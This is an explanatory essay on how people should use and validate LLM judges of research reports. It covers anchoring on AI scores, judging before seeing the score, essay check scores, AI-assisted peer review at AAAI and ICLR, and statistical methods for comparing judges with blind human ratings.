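Professionals defer too. PsyPost describes an experiment in which over 1,300 Greek teachers graded student work and saw a score that the researchers had made wrong on purpose. A label attributed the score either to AI or to another teacher. Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh score if it had the AI label, and the resulting "fairness gap" was 22% larger, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. This is a relative figure, so we can't tell from it how many teachers left the wrong score in place. Both groups saw a score first, so the comparison measures only the effect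 of the label. The effect of seeing any score could be much larger.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures how far each person moves. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with an AI estimate. The measure is

$$\text{shift} = \frac{|e_2 - e_1|}{|e_2 - a| + |e_2 - e_1|}$$

where $e_1$ is the expert's estimate alone, $e_2$ is the estimate with AI and $a$ is the AI's estimate. An expert who ignores the AI has a shift of 0, and one who adopts its estimate has a shift of 1.

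A team that logs both verdicts can calculate this shift for reports if its readers give numerical scores. If a reader would have given a report 5 but settles on 7 after seeing the judge's 8, the shift is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67. A large shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because the judge may be right, so the study also counts the cases in which an expert was right alone but gave a wrong final answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

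Deferring completely to the judge can be worse than having no human involved. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses a setting where an algorithm presents a shortlist and a person picks one item from it. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, because the person adds no knowledge and makes mistakes in following the ranking. Few readers would defer this completely, but a tired reader choosing among 16 drafts might come close.

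### Judging before seeing the score

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the obvious remedy with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray. The others recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took no longer overall. They rated the AI less useful, rarely changed their minds when it disagreed with them, and were less likely to ask a colleague about a disagreement. They seem to have anchored on their own first verdicts.

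This is a drawback when the AI is good. In this experiment, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who judged first ignored advice that would often have helped them. But the accuracy of the group that saw the AI's findings straight away improved only slightly, because it also accepted much of the wrong advice. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully.

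Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. Of three that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found that judging first brought a marginal gain in performance, one found no difference, and one found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) mentions a study in which accuracy was about the same either way, but people who judged first were 65% more likely to revise their answers. So the radiologists' reluctance to revise may not be typical.

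Judging a report before seeing the LLM's score reliably makes a person's verdict more independent, but it may not make the final decision more accurate. For research reports, the independence is probably still worthwhile. Comparing the first verdict with the final one shows how much the score changes people's decisions, and the first verdict can be used to check the LLM judge, while one given after seeing the score cannot. Judging first also adds little work, because the analyst has to read the report anyway. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) also suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end to limit anchoring. A weaker alternative is to show the judge's output only when a reader asks for it.

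### Showing reasons instead of a number

The judge's reasons may deserve more space on the screen than its score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with Thakur and colleagues' study of trivia answers. They had three models evaluate 12 science units for American schools on nine criteria. For each criterion, a model gave a score from 0 to 3, reasons with evidence from the unit, and a suggestion for improvement. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each part.

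| Model | Average score | Experts accepted score | Experts accepted reasons | Experts accepted suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 2.66 | 69.6% | 86.1% | 82.5% |

The experts accepted 86.1% of the reasons but only 69.6% of the scores. Nearly all of this gap comes from Claude, which gave much the same reasons as the other models but harsher scores. For GPT-4o, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

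The sample also favoured generous judges, because all 12 units came from programmes with an established reputation for quality. Gemini gave nearly everything a 3, and a judge that gave only 3s would probably have done about as well. The study can't show whether the experts would have accepted the models' scores for bad units.

The experts never scored the units before seeing the models' output, so anchoring may have raised all of these figures. An expert can also accept a judge's reason without noticing that it omits the worst fault.

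Even so, one of the examples shows why reasons are more useful than numbers. In one lesson, pupils design insulation to keep a cup of water warm. Claude scored it 1 because pupils didn't have to explain why their design worked. Gemini scored it 3 because pupils analysed real temperature data and revised their models. GPT-4o scored it 2 and gave little evidence. The average of 2 would suggest that the lesson was mediocre and that the judges roughly agreed. A teacher who reads the reasons learns that the lesson has good practical work but lacks a written explanation, and can decide whether to add one.

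The human experts differed in the same way. For a lesson on balancing sculptures, one gave a 3 for the way pupils tested and revised their ideas, and the other gave a 1 because nothing prompted the pupils to use concepts such as force. The two experts agreed modestly across subjects, with a kappa of 0.29 to 0.49.

A judge's reasons can mislead too, especially if they sound plausible and the reader doesn't check them. *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of task, found that models scored teaching materials moderately well but had difficulty extracting reliable, precise evidence from long documents. The software should therefore confirm that each quoted passage occurs in the report, and show it in context. A reader can check an objection to a particular passage in a minute or two, but can't check a score of 6 given without reasons.

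### Essay scoring: checking a mark or changing it

Automated essay scoring has a longer record of using machine scores in a supporting role. The GRE, a graduate school admissions test, includes essays, and its maker, ETS, developed a scoring program called e-rater.

In 2004, Bridgeman proposed a way to use e-rater without letting it determine anyone's mark. According to ETS, the program would score each essay in the background, and software would compare its score with one human rater's. If the two agreed, the human score would stand. If not, a second person would read the essay to find out whether, for example, the first rater had been tired or the essay had features that misled the program. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) call a score used this way a check score, and explain that after a disagreement the final mark was the average of the two human scores.

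ETS began using e-rater this way in 2008, with scores from 0 to 6 and a threshold of half a point, according to the test preparation company PowerScore. Suppose a human rater gives an essay 4. If e-rater gives it 4.3, the mark is 4. If e-rater gives it 3.2, a second person reads it. If that person gives it 5, the mark is 4.5, the average of the two human scores.

This goes slightly beyond advisory use, since an automatic step acts on the score. But that step can only bring in another person, so a wrong machine score mostly costs money. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* by deliberately biasing the program. Using the biased program as a check increased the need for extra human readings by 5% to 8%.

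The check misses mistakes that the person and the program both make. If both overrate a fluent essay with a weak argument, nobody reads it again.

Rupp, Bridgeman and colleagues (2017) later argued for combining human and machine scores instead. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* describes one such rule, which averages the two scores if they closely agree and otherwise averages two human scores. Under this rule, the essay with a 4 and a 4.3 would get 4.15.

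If a human rater and a program make equally large, independent random errors, the average of their scores has about 30% less error than either score alone. When the program's score is used only as a check, it affects the result only if the two scores differ by more than the threshold.

But averaging also adds the program's consistent errors to the marks. E-rater's average scores for some demographic groups differed notably from human scores. If it scored one group of test takers 0.4 points too low, averaging would lower their marks by about 0.2 points, while a check with a half-point threshold would leave most of them unchanged. Averaging also gives test takers a reason to write for the program, and using its score only as a check largely removes that reason.

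A consultancy could adapt the check for research reports by sending a report to a second analyst whenever the first analyst and the judge disagree strongly. The first analyst would have to decide without seeing the judge's score, or the two would disagree too rarely for the check to work.

### AI assistance at two conferences

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that every paper that entered full review for the 2026 AAAI conference received one advisory AI review. The system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, and OpenAI covered the cost with donated credits.

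The organizers clearly labelled each AI review and did not replace any human reviewers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Senior committee members could read them alongside at least two human reviews when deciding which papers went forward. The system saved its logs and intermediate results for auditing, and people inspected the output of a first batch before the rest went ahead.

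In a survey with 5,834 responses about human and AI reviews, 53.9% of those asked found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria, particularly for finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues, and their written comments often criticized how the AI reviews assessed a paper's novelty and significance.

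Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it had changed their evaluation, though the true figure may be higher because people don't always notice what influences them. Participation was voluntary. Every paper got an AI review, so we can't tell whether the reviews changed which papers the conference accepted.

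Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 faults in published papers. According to a model that checked the reviews, the system found 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The system found 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, which fits the survey comments.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that gave AI a more limited role. ICLR ran the trial in late 2024, during peer review for its 2025 conference, using a system that commented on reviews instead of papers. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point out a passage in the paper that answered the reviewer's question, or flag an unprofessional remark. It didn't see the reviewer's scores. Authors and other reviewers never saw the comments,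 and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

The trial covered 44,831 reviews, and the organizers randomly selected about half of them for feedback. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89% of 100 cases, though all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

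Average scores changed no more than in the control group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of those with none. Thakkar and colleagues report that this difference isn't statistically significant, but given the group sizes, the true effect could range from almost nothing to an increase of about three percentage points. The trial therefore doesn't rule out some influence on decisions.

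The ICLR design avoids most of the anchoring problem because reviewers had already reached a verdict and the AI didn't give one. A judge of research reports could work the same way by prompting an analyst who wrote "weak evidence" to specify which claims they meant.

### The case for giving the score more power

People are a poor safeguard if their own decisions are unreliable. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that some AI reviewers lowered a paper's rating when it disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. But it also cites the NeurIPS result and warns against concluding that reviewing should be left to people alone. It describes tedious, objective work, such as checking claims and reproducing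 results, as the most promising use of AI in reviewing.

Human graders also know things about students that shouldn't affect a mark. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites evidence of racial and gender bias among teachers, and of a halo effect, where earlier experiences with a student influence later grades. It compares GPT's grades with human grades on 70 exams to explore whether AI can help find inconsistent marks.

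Cost also favors using LLM judges. In the Rwandan study, clinicians were far more expensive than any judge. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. An organization that requires a human verdict on every report will either produce fewer reports or check them less carefully.

A judge's score is also wasted if the analyst ignores it. Suppose an analyst finds 60% of serious faults and a judge independently finds 40%. Together they could find 76%, but if the analyst never acts on the judge's objections, the figure stays at 60%. The radiologists who judged first show that this can happen even when the AI is better than the human.

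These are good reasons to consult the judge, but they don't show that it should make the decision. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human review scores, while AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49. The AI reviewers also gave much higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

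The paper also reports that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, at 0.822 versus 0.710 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That comparison favors the human scores, because conferences base their decisions partly on them. The low correlation is harder to dismiss, though some of it must be due to disagreement among people.

Replacing inconsistent people with a consistent judge may also make errors harder to correct. Authors can now submit a rejected paper to another conference, where a different committee may accept it. If every conference used the same judge, the paper would probably be rejected each time.

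### When a stronger role is defensible

High agreement with human graders isn't enough to let an AI judge's scores decide results. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), AI and human totals on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97, but the AI's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average. That difference can change the grade of a student just below a boundary. The study concludes that the system is reliable enough to assist instructors, but not to replace them for students near a boundary.

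The same reasoning suggests automating the clear cases and leaving the rest to people. But a research report can score high and still contain a serious error, so a person also needs to check some of the high-scoring reports.

The damage a wrong decision can do matters more than the size of the score. A program can reasonably use the judge to choose which of several drafts an analyst opens first, as long as it keeps the others. It can also send a report back once to repair broken links. Both decisions are easy to reverse, while sending a report to a client, deleting the unused drafts or training the writer model is much harder to undo.

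The judge should also be separate from the model that writes the reports. At a minimum, the two should come from different developers, and the writer model shouldn't see the judge's scores or comments. This separation doesn't remove the errors that most models share, so it isn't enough to justify automation without human checks.

Those checks have to be done on the judge now in use. A team that validated its judge on short market summaries in March can't rely on the result in October if it has since changed the model, the prompt or the kind of report. The score should go back to being advisory until someone repeats the validation.

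Finally, people should regularly read a random sample of the reports that passed as well as those that failed. Reading only the failures can reveal that the judge is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. If 5% of passed reports have a serious fault, a random sample of 60 passed reports has about a 95% chance of including at least one with such a fault. The readers must be able to recognize the fault, and they shouldn't know the score or whether the report passed until they have recorded their own verdict.

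## Checking a judge against human assessments

Published agreement figures depend so much on the systems, raters and scoring rules used that they can't show how often a judge will be wrong about a particular team's reports. To find out, the team needs to have people rate a sample of those reports and compare their ratings with the judge's.

### The decision and the sample

The team should first write down the decision the score will inform, because this determines which errors matter. If the consultancy from the previous section wants reports that pass the judge to skip a second reader, it needs to know how many unacceptable reports the judge passes. If it only wanted to choose between two deep research agents, it would need to know whether the judge's average scores rank them correctly. The team should also set the error rate it could tolerate before seeing results, since almost any figure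 can seem good enough afterwards.

The sample should come from the systems and kinds of questions the team uses, and it must include enough bad reports. If 5% of the reports are unacceptable, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten. A judge that catches eight of those ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The consultancy can add reports that are likely to be bad, such as ones that clients complained about. It shouldn't choose them for their low scores, because the check is meant to find bad reports with high scores. Copies of sound reports with planted errors can fill gaps, though planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. The consultancy should label these additions, because only the random part of the sample shows how common bad reports are.

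### The raters and their criteria

At least two qualified people should rate each report independently. If only one person rates it, a disagreement with the judge could be the judge's error or the rater's, and the data would not help to tell which.

Human raters also need to use the same criteria as the judge. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the raters' criteria differed from the judge's. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what maths teachers and their interviewers meant in 712 interview excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations on criteria such as faithfulness, correctness and coherence, while three people rated each of 60 interpretations on accuracy, preservation of nuance, and coherence.

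When averaged by model, the judge's scores broadly followed the direction of the human ratings but differed substantially in size. Its faithfulness and correctness scores did not match the human ratings of individual excerpts, particularly where the meaning was not literal. The judge may have misread these excerpts, but it was also measuring something different from the human raters. Han and colleagues conclude that such judges are better for eliminating weak models than for replacing human judgment. Even that use needs more evidence, because the study had only 12 human-rated interpretations per model.

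Comparing the judge's scores with human scores on the same criteria shows whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric captures what makes a report good. The raters should therefore also give an overall verdict, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", before they score the criteria, so that the criteria don't influence it.

Criteria can also change while people are using them. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, cite evidence that evaluators add, split and revise criteria as they see more outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". An analyst might start by accepting any market forecast with a source, then become stricter after reading a report whose only source is a press release, so that earlier and later ratings follow different standards.

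A pilot reduces this problem. The raters can grade 20 or so reports, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the criteria and then apply the final version to reports they haven't seen. If the criteria change again, someone has to regrade the earlier reports. The pilot reports can also be used to adjust the judge's prompt, which should be finished before the main comparison starts.

### Why raters must not see the judge's scores

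The easiest way to collect human assessments is to show people the judge's scores and ask whether they agree. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Tale of Two Graphs* to support their evaluation of DualGraph, a deep research agent developed mainly at Microsoft. They took ten reports from *DeepResearch Bench*, five by DualGraph and five by OpenAI's agent, with 254 criteria in total. Five people read each report and the reference report, then marked the judge's score and reasoning on each criterion as "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

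The five human assessors marked 1,238 of 1,270 judgments as reasonable, or 97.5%. All five accepted the judge's score and reasoning on 88.6% of the criteria. Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

When experts scored reports from the same benchmark without seeing the judge's scores, the judge agreed with them on which of two reports was better only about 71% of the time. Anchoring can't explain the whole gap between the two figures, because they measure different things. Accepting a score as reasonable is a much weaker form of agreement than choosing the same score. A person who would have given a report 7 out of 10 might accept anything from 5 to 9, so a judge could rank many pairs of reports wrongly without giving a single score that this person calls unreasonable.

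But anchoring probably contributed too. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers labelling quotes were about twice as likely to choose GPT-4's labels when these appeared as suggestions. Someone validating GPT-4 against those workers' answers would conclude that most of its labels were correct, but would conclude that most of the same labels were wrong if they used answers from workers who saw no suggestions.

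Shi and colleagues hid which system had written each report. This prevents favouritism towards a system, but it doesn't make the ratings independent of the judge. A validation study needs to hide both the system's identity and the judge's verdicts from the raters, who also shouldn't see each other's verdicts until they have recorded their own.

After the blind ratings are complete, it is still useful to show raters the judge's reasons, because they may find that it correctly identified a fault they overlooked. The team should record these corrections separately and keep the original ratings, since only those were made without the judge's influence.

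### Measuring the human ceiling

Before comparing the judge with the raters, the team should compare the raters with each other, because in some fields they differ widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of the answer's average.

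To validate their judge, Nagl and colleagues used 45 answers to 15 exam-style cases. For each case, one answer came from a person working without AI, one from a person working with AI, and one from a model. Five reviewers split the answers so that each received three blind reviews. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest scores for an answer differed by 23.9 points on average.

It is misleading to compare a judge's correlation with the average of three reviewers to the correlation between two individual reviewers. Averaging removes some of the reviewers' random error, so a judge normally correlates more strongly with the average than with one reviewer. For the model-written answers, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.69, which implies that a fourth reviewer as consistent as the other three should correlate with their average at roughly 0.77. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated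 with that average at 0.64. This suggests that it falls short of a human reviewer, but 15 answers are too few to prove it.

### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon and colleagues propose a formal way to decide whether a judge can take the place of one human rater. Nagl and colleagues apply it to their reviewers as follows:

1. Leave out one reviewer and use the other reviewers' grades as the reference.
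2. For each answer that the left-out reviewer graded, check whether the judge or that reviewer came closer to the reference. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of answers on which the reviewer came at least as close, $\rho_h$, and the same share for the judge, $\rho_f$.
4. Test whether the reviewer's lead, $\rho_h - \rho_f$, is smaller than a fixed allowance, $\varepsilon$. If the evidence for this is statistically significant, the judge wins against that reviewer.
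5. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, $\omega$, which is the share of reviewers the judge wins against. The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose three reviewers give an answer 60, 70 and 74 points, and the judge gives it 68. When we leave out the first reviewer, the judge's score is closer to both of the remaining scores than the first reviewer's is, so this answer counts in the judge's favor.

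The allowance exists because a judge costs less than a person, so it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.15, a judge that came closer on 45% of answers, against 55% for the reviewer, could still win given enough answers. The usual allowance is 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.20 for experts, whose time costs more. The 0.20 setting is more lenient because the judge can trail by a larger margin and still win, although Nagl and colleagues call it the stricter one.

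A judge that passes this test follows the reviewers' shared opinion about as well as one of them does. If the reviewers hardly agree with each other, there is little shared opinion to follow, and a mediocre judge can pass. If they all overlook the same kind of error, a judge that also overlooks it is not penalized. The test therefore complements a separate count of the bad reports that the judge accepts.

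Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models and found that the models could replace human annotators in some cases but not others. The original version suits projects where the same people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for projects where different people rate different items, which is more realistic for long reports. It draws many random samples of the rated items, each with several human ratings per item. In each sample, it replaces one of these ratings with the judge's and checks whether this lowers agreement among the ratings. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the real cases tested.

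### A pass on human answers and a failure on model answers

Nagl and colleagues ran the original test twice, once with the blind reviewers as the reference and once with a single expert, the person who had written the case. In the second version, the judge and each blind reviewer were compared by how close they came to that expert's grade. GPT-5.4-mini had the same winning rates in both:

| Answers | Number | Winning rate | Result |
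|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, half of them with AI help | 30 | 0.60 | Pass |
| Written by models | 15 | 0.00 | Fail |

A team that had validated this judge on student answers would have approved it and then used it on model-written text, where it failed.

A winning rate of 0.00 means only that the judge had no statistically reliable wins. It can still do better than some reviewers. In the version with blind reviewers, GPT-5.4-mini came closer than two of the five reviewers more often than not, but it shared only nine model-written answers with each of them, too few for a modest lead to be statistically reliable. With another reviewer, it shared 11 answers and came at least as close on only one.

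GPT-5.4-mini's pass is just as uncertain. With five reviewers, the winning rate can only move in steps of 0.20, and its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95. When Nagl and colleagues left out two answers that another judge had failed to score, GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 0.60 to 0.80. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 answers of each kind, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. Nagl and colleagues call the pass a promising direction rather than an established result.

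The difference between human and model answers is more convincing because it appeared in other judges too. None of the six judges passed when the answers were model-written, and the highest winning rate was 0.20, for Claude Opus 4.7. Two judges also overscored model-written answers by much more than human-written ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written answers 6.8 points above the reviewers' average and model-written answers 18.2 points above it. For Qwen3.5-397B, the gap grew from 8.7 to 16.7 points. Subtracting the bias found on human-written answers would therefore have left a bias on model-written answers of 11.4 points for Gemini and 8.0 points for Qwen.

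The six judges ranked the benchmark's 12 systems very similarly, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-5.4-mini and the others. But when each judge applied the same pass mark of 50 points to the same answers, the share that passed ranged from 58% to 88%, a difference that comparing rankings alone would not have revealed.

### A looser test of human-like agreement

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a simpler test. They had 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and give each one 0, 0.5 or 1. Three people did the same task. A judge first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which removed 18 models. The remaining judges then had to agree with the three people about as well as the people agreed with each other:

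$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the three people, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the kappas for the three pairs of people. A judge with $z$ between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". The top tier includes both kinds and has 27 judges.

The second step is a useful addition, because correlation ignores how strict a judge is.

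But this test is looser than the alternative annotator test. A judge can pass even if it agrees with people less well than they agree with each other, as long as the shortfall is within one standard deviation. That standard deviation comes from three numbers, so the passing range depends heavily on which three people took part. If one of them was careless, the range widens and weaker judges pass.

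The published scores also don't fit the formula. The average kappa between people was 0.801, but Llama 3.1 70B has a positive $z$ of 0.61 even though its kappa, 0.798, is below that average. The scores would fit if the baseline was about 0.78. With a baseline of 0.801 and the same standard deviation, only about 16 of the 27 judges would have reached the top tier.

The task is also much easier than judging a research report, because the judge can see the correct answer. A model that ranks in the top tier is worth trying as a judge of reports, but it still needs to be checked on the reports themselves.

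### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Human ratings can also correct the judge's overall results. Suppose the consultancy's judge passes 800 of its 1,000 reports. To find out how many are really acceptable, the consultancy uses 200 reports from earlier months that analysts have already rated blind:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 108 | 6 | 114 |
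| Not acceptable | 52 | 34 | 86 |

The judge passes 95% of the acceptable reports but catches only 40% of the unacceptable ones.

Let $a$ be the true share of acceptable reports, $s$ the share of acceptable reports that the judge passes, and $c$ the share of unacceptable reports that it catches. The judge's pass rate $P$ combines correct passes and wrong ones:

$$P = a s + (1-a)(1-c)$$

Solving for $a$ gives

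$$a = \frac{P + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.40 - 1}{0.95 + 0.40 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.35} \approx 57\%$$

So a pass rate of 80% corresponds to only about 570 acceptable reports. The judge would pass about 542 of these and 258 of the 430 unacceptable ones. A report that passes is acceptable about 68% of the time, compared with 57% for a report picked at random. This improvement is far too small for the consultancy to let passed reports skip the second reader. A failure is more informative, because about 86% of failed reports are unacceptable, so the consultancy could reasonably use the judge to send reports to a second reader.

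The corrected figure is also uncertain. Its approximate standard error is

$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N} + \frac{a^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-a)^2 c(1-c)}{n_0}}$$

where $N$ is the number of reports the judge scored, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable reports with human ratings. This comes to about 8 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 73%.

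Most of the uncertainty comes from the catch rate, which was estimated from 86 reports. Dividing by 0.35 makes every error almost three times as large. Having the judge score a million reports instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only to about 43% to 71%. Rating more unacceptable reports or using a better judge would help more.

A weak judge also makes changes in quality harder to see. If the share of acceptable reports fell from 57% to 30%, this judge's pass rate would fall only from 80% to about 70%, and a manager watching the pass rate might underestimate the decline.

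The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new reports as on the old ones. If the 86 bad reports were unusually easy to recognize, the true catch rate is below 40% and the share of acceptable reports is lower than the formula's estimate. *BenGER* shows how much a judge's errors can change when a different kind of writer produces the text.

### How many human ratings a judge can save

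The consultancy would do better to draw the 200 reports at random from the 1,000. If the analysts then found 114 acceptable, it could estimate the share directly, without the judge. The estimate would still be 57%, but its interval would be about 50% to 64%, much narrower than the interval for the corrected estimate.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small random sample of human ratings with a large number of model verdicts. In its simplest form, the estimate is

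$$\hat{a} = \bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} + (\bar{h}_{\text{rated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}})$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the judge's pass rate and $\bar{h}$ is the share that people accept. The judge supplies a first estimate from the 800 reports that nobody has rated, and the human ratings correct its average error. Suppose it passes 80% of both groups. People accept 57% of the rated reports, so the correction is −23 points and the estimate is 0.80 − 0.23, or 57%.

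This correction stays valid however bad the judge is, but a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. In a refined version, the judge's contribution gets a weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data:

$$\hat{a} = \bar{h}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}})$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the judge has no influence, and with $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the same as the simple one. Here the best $\lambda$ is about 0.42.

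| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 80% | ±2.5 points |
| Correction with ratings of older reports | 57% | ±16 points |
| 200 random human ratings, no judge | 57% | ±6.9 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±7.3 points |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 57% | ±6.3 points |

The only estimate that is badly wrong has the smallest margin of error. The judge also adds very little to the human ratings. The weighted method is about as precise as 234 human ratings would be, so the judge's 800 verdicts improve precision about as much as 34 more ratings from analysts would.

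The saving in human ratings depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With an unlimited supply of reports that humans haven't rated, the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction $\rho^2$. The correlation in this example is 0.42, so the saving is at most 18%. At 0.38, roughly the correlation for individual reports in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, it would be at most 14%. Halving the number of human ratings would require a correlation of about 0.71.

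Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a more general limit in 2024. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. For example, suppose the writer model and the judge each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, but never the same ones. The judge then disagrees with the writer on 20% of the questions and is wrong in half of those cases. Even with no shared errors, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is only 0.67, and the saving in human labels is 44%.

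This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger model to judge them. A judge can avoid this limit if it has information the writer lacked, such as an expert's notes, that makes it more accurate than the writer. These methods only correct an average, so the consultancy still wouldn't know which of its 800 passed reports are the bad ones.

### When experts legitimately disagree

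Most of these calculations assume that each report has a correct label. Sometimes analysts disagree only because one of them missed an invented figure, and they can settle this by checking the source. But one analyst may reject a report for speculating about prices in 2035, while another thinks the client asked for that. A majority vote would hide this difference of opinion and count the judge as wrong whenever it agreed with the minority.

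Guerdan and colleagues (2025) studied cases where more than one rating is reasonable. Human raters usually have to choose a single label, even when they think two are defensible. Raters and judges may then resolve the same ambiguity differently, which looks like an error by the judge. Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters select every label they consider reasonable.

This can change which judge looks better. Suppose that 70 of 100 reports have a clear verdict, and that either verdict is reasonable for the other 30:

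| | Matches on 70 clear reports | Matches with the majority on 30 ambiguous reports | Total agreement | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 15 | 78% | 7 |
| Judge B | 56 | 24 | 80% | 14 |

Judge B has higher agreement but makes twice as many real errors. With single labels, an evaluator would choose the wrong judge.

The raters in the DualGraph study also assessed whether the judge's scores were reasonable, but only after seeing them. If people state in advance which scores they would accept, the judge's scores can't influence their answers. An evaluator should also report how many scores people accepted per report, because high agreement means very little if they accept almost any score.

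Some disagreements come from stable differences in what people value. If one group of experts cares most about coverage and another about sources, the team should report the judge's agreement with each group separately. Someone then has to decide whose standard the reports should meet, which more ratings won't settle. If the disagreement comes from a vague criterion instead, the team can rewrite the criterion and have people rate the reports again.

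### Advice from Google and the UK AI Security Institute

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges. The guidance recommends running the judge several times on the same output to measure how much its scores vary, and comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance. It also recommends using several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two models score the same output.

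Checking against human assessments is the most important part of validating a judge, because a judge that scores consistently across repeated runs may still be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's scores for the same model-written legal answer had a standard deviation of only 3.45 points, but on those answers it failed the alternative annotator test, which compares a judge with human annotators.

Google suggests that comparing several models can reveal deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. This is a reasonable way to flag possible problems. In *BenGER*, a comparison would have shown that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored model-written answers far higher than GPT-5.4-mini did, but only the human grades showed which model's scores were closer to the reviewers'. Comparing judges also won't reveal an error they share.

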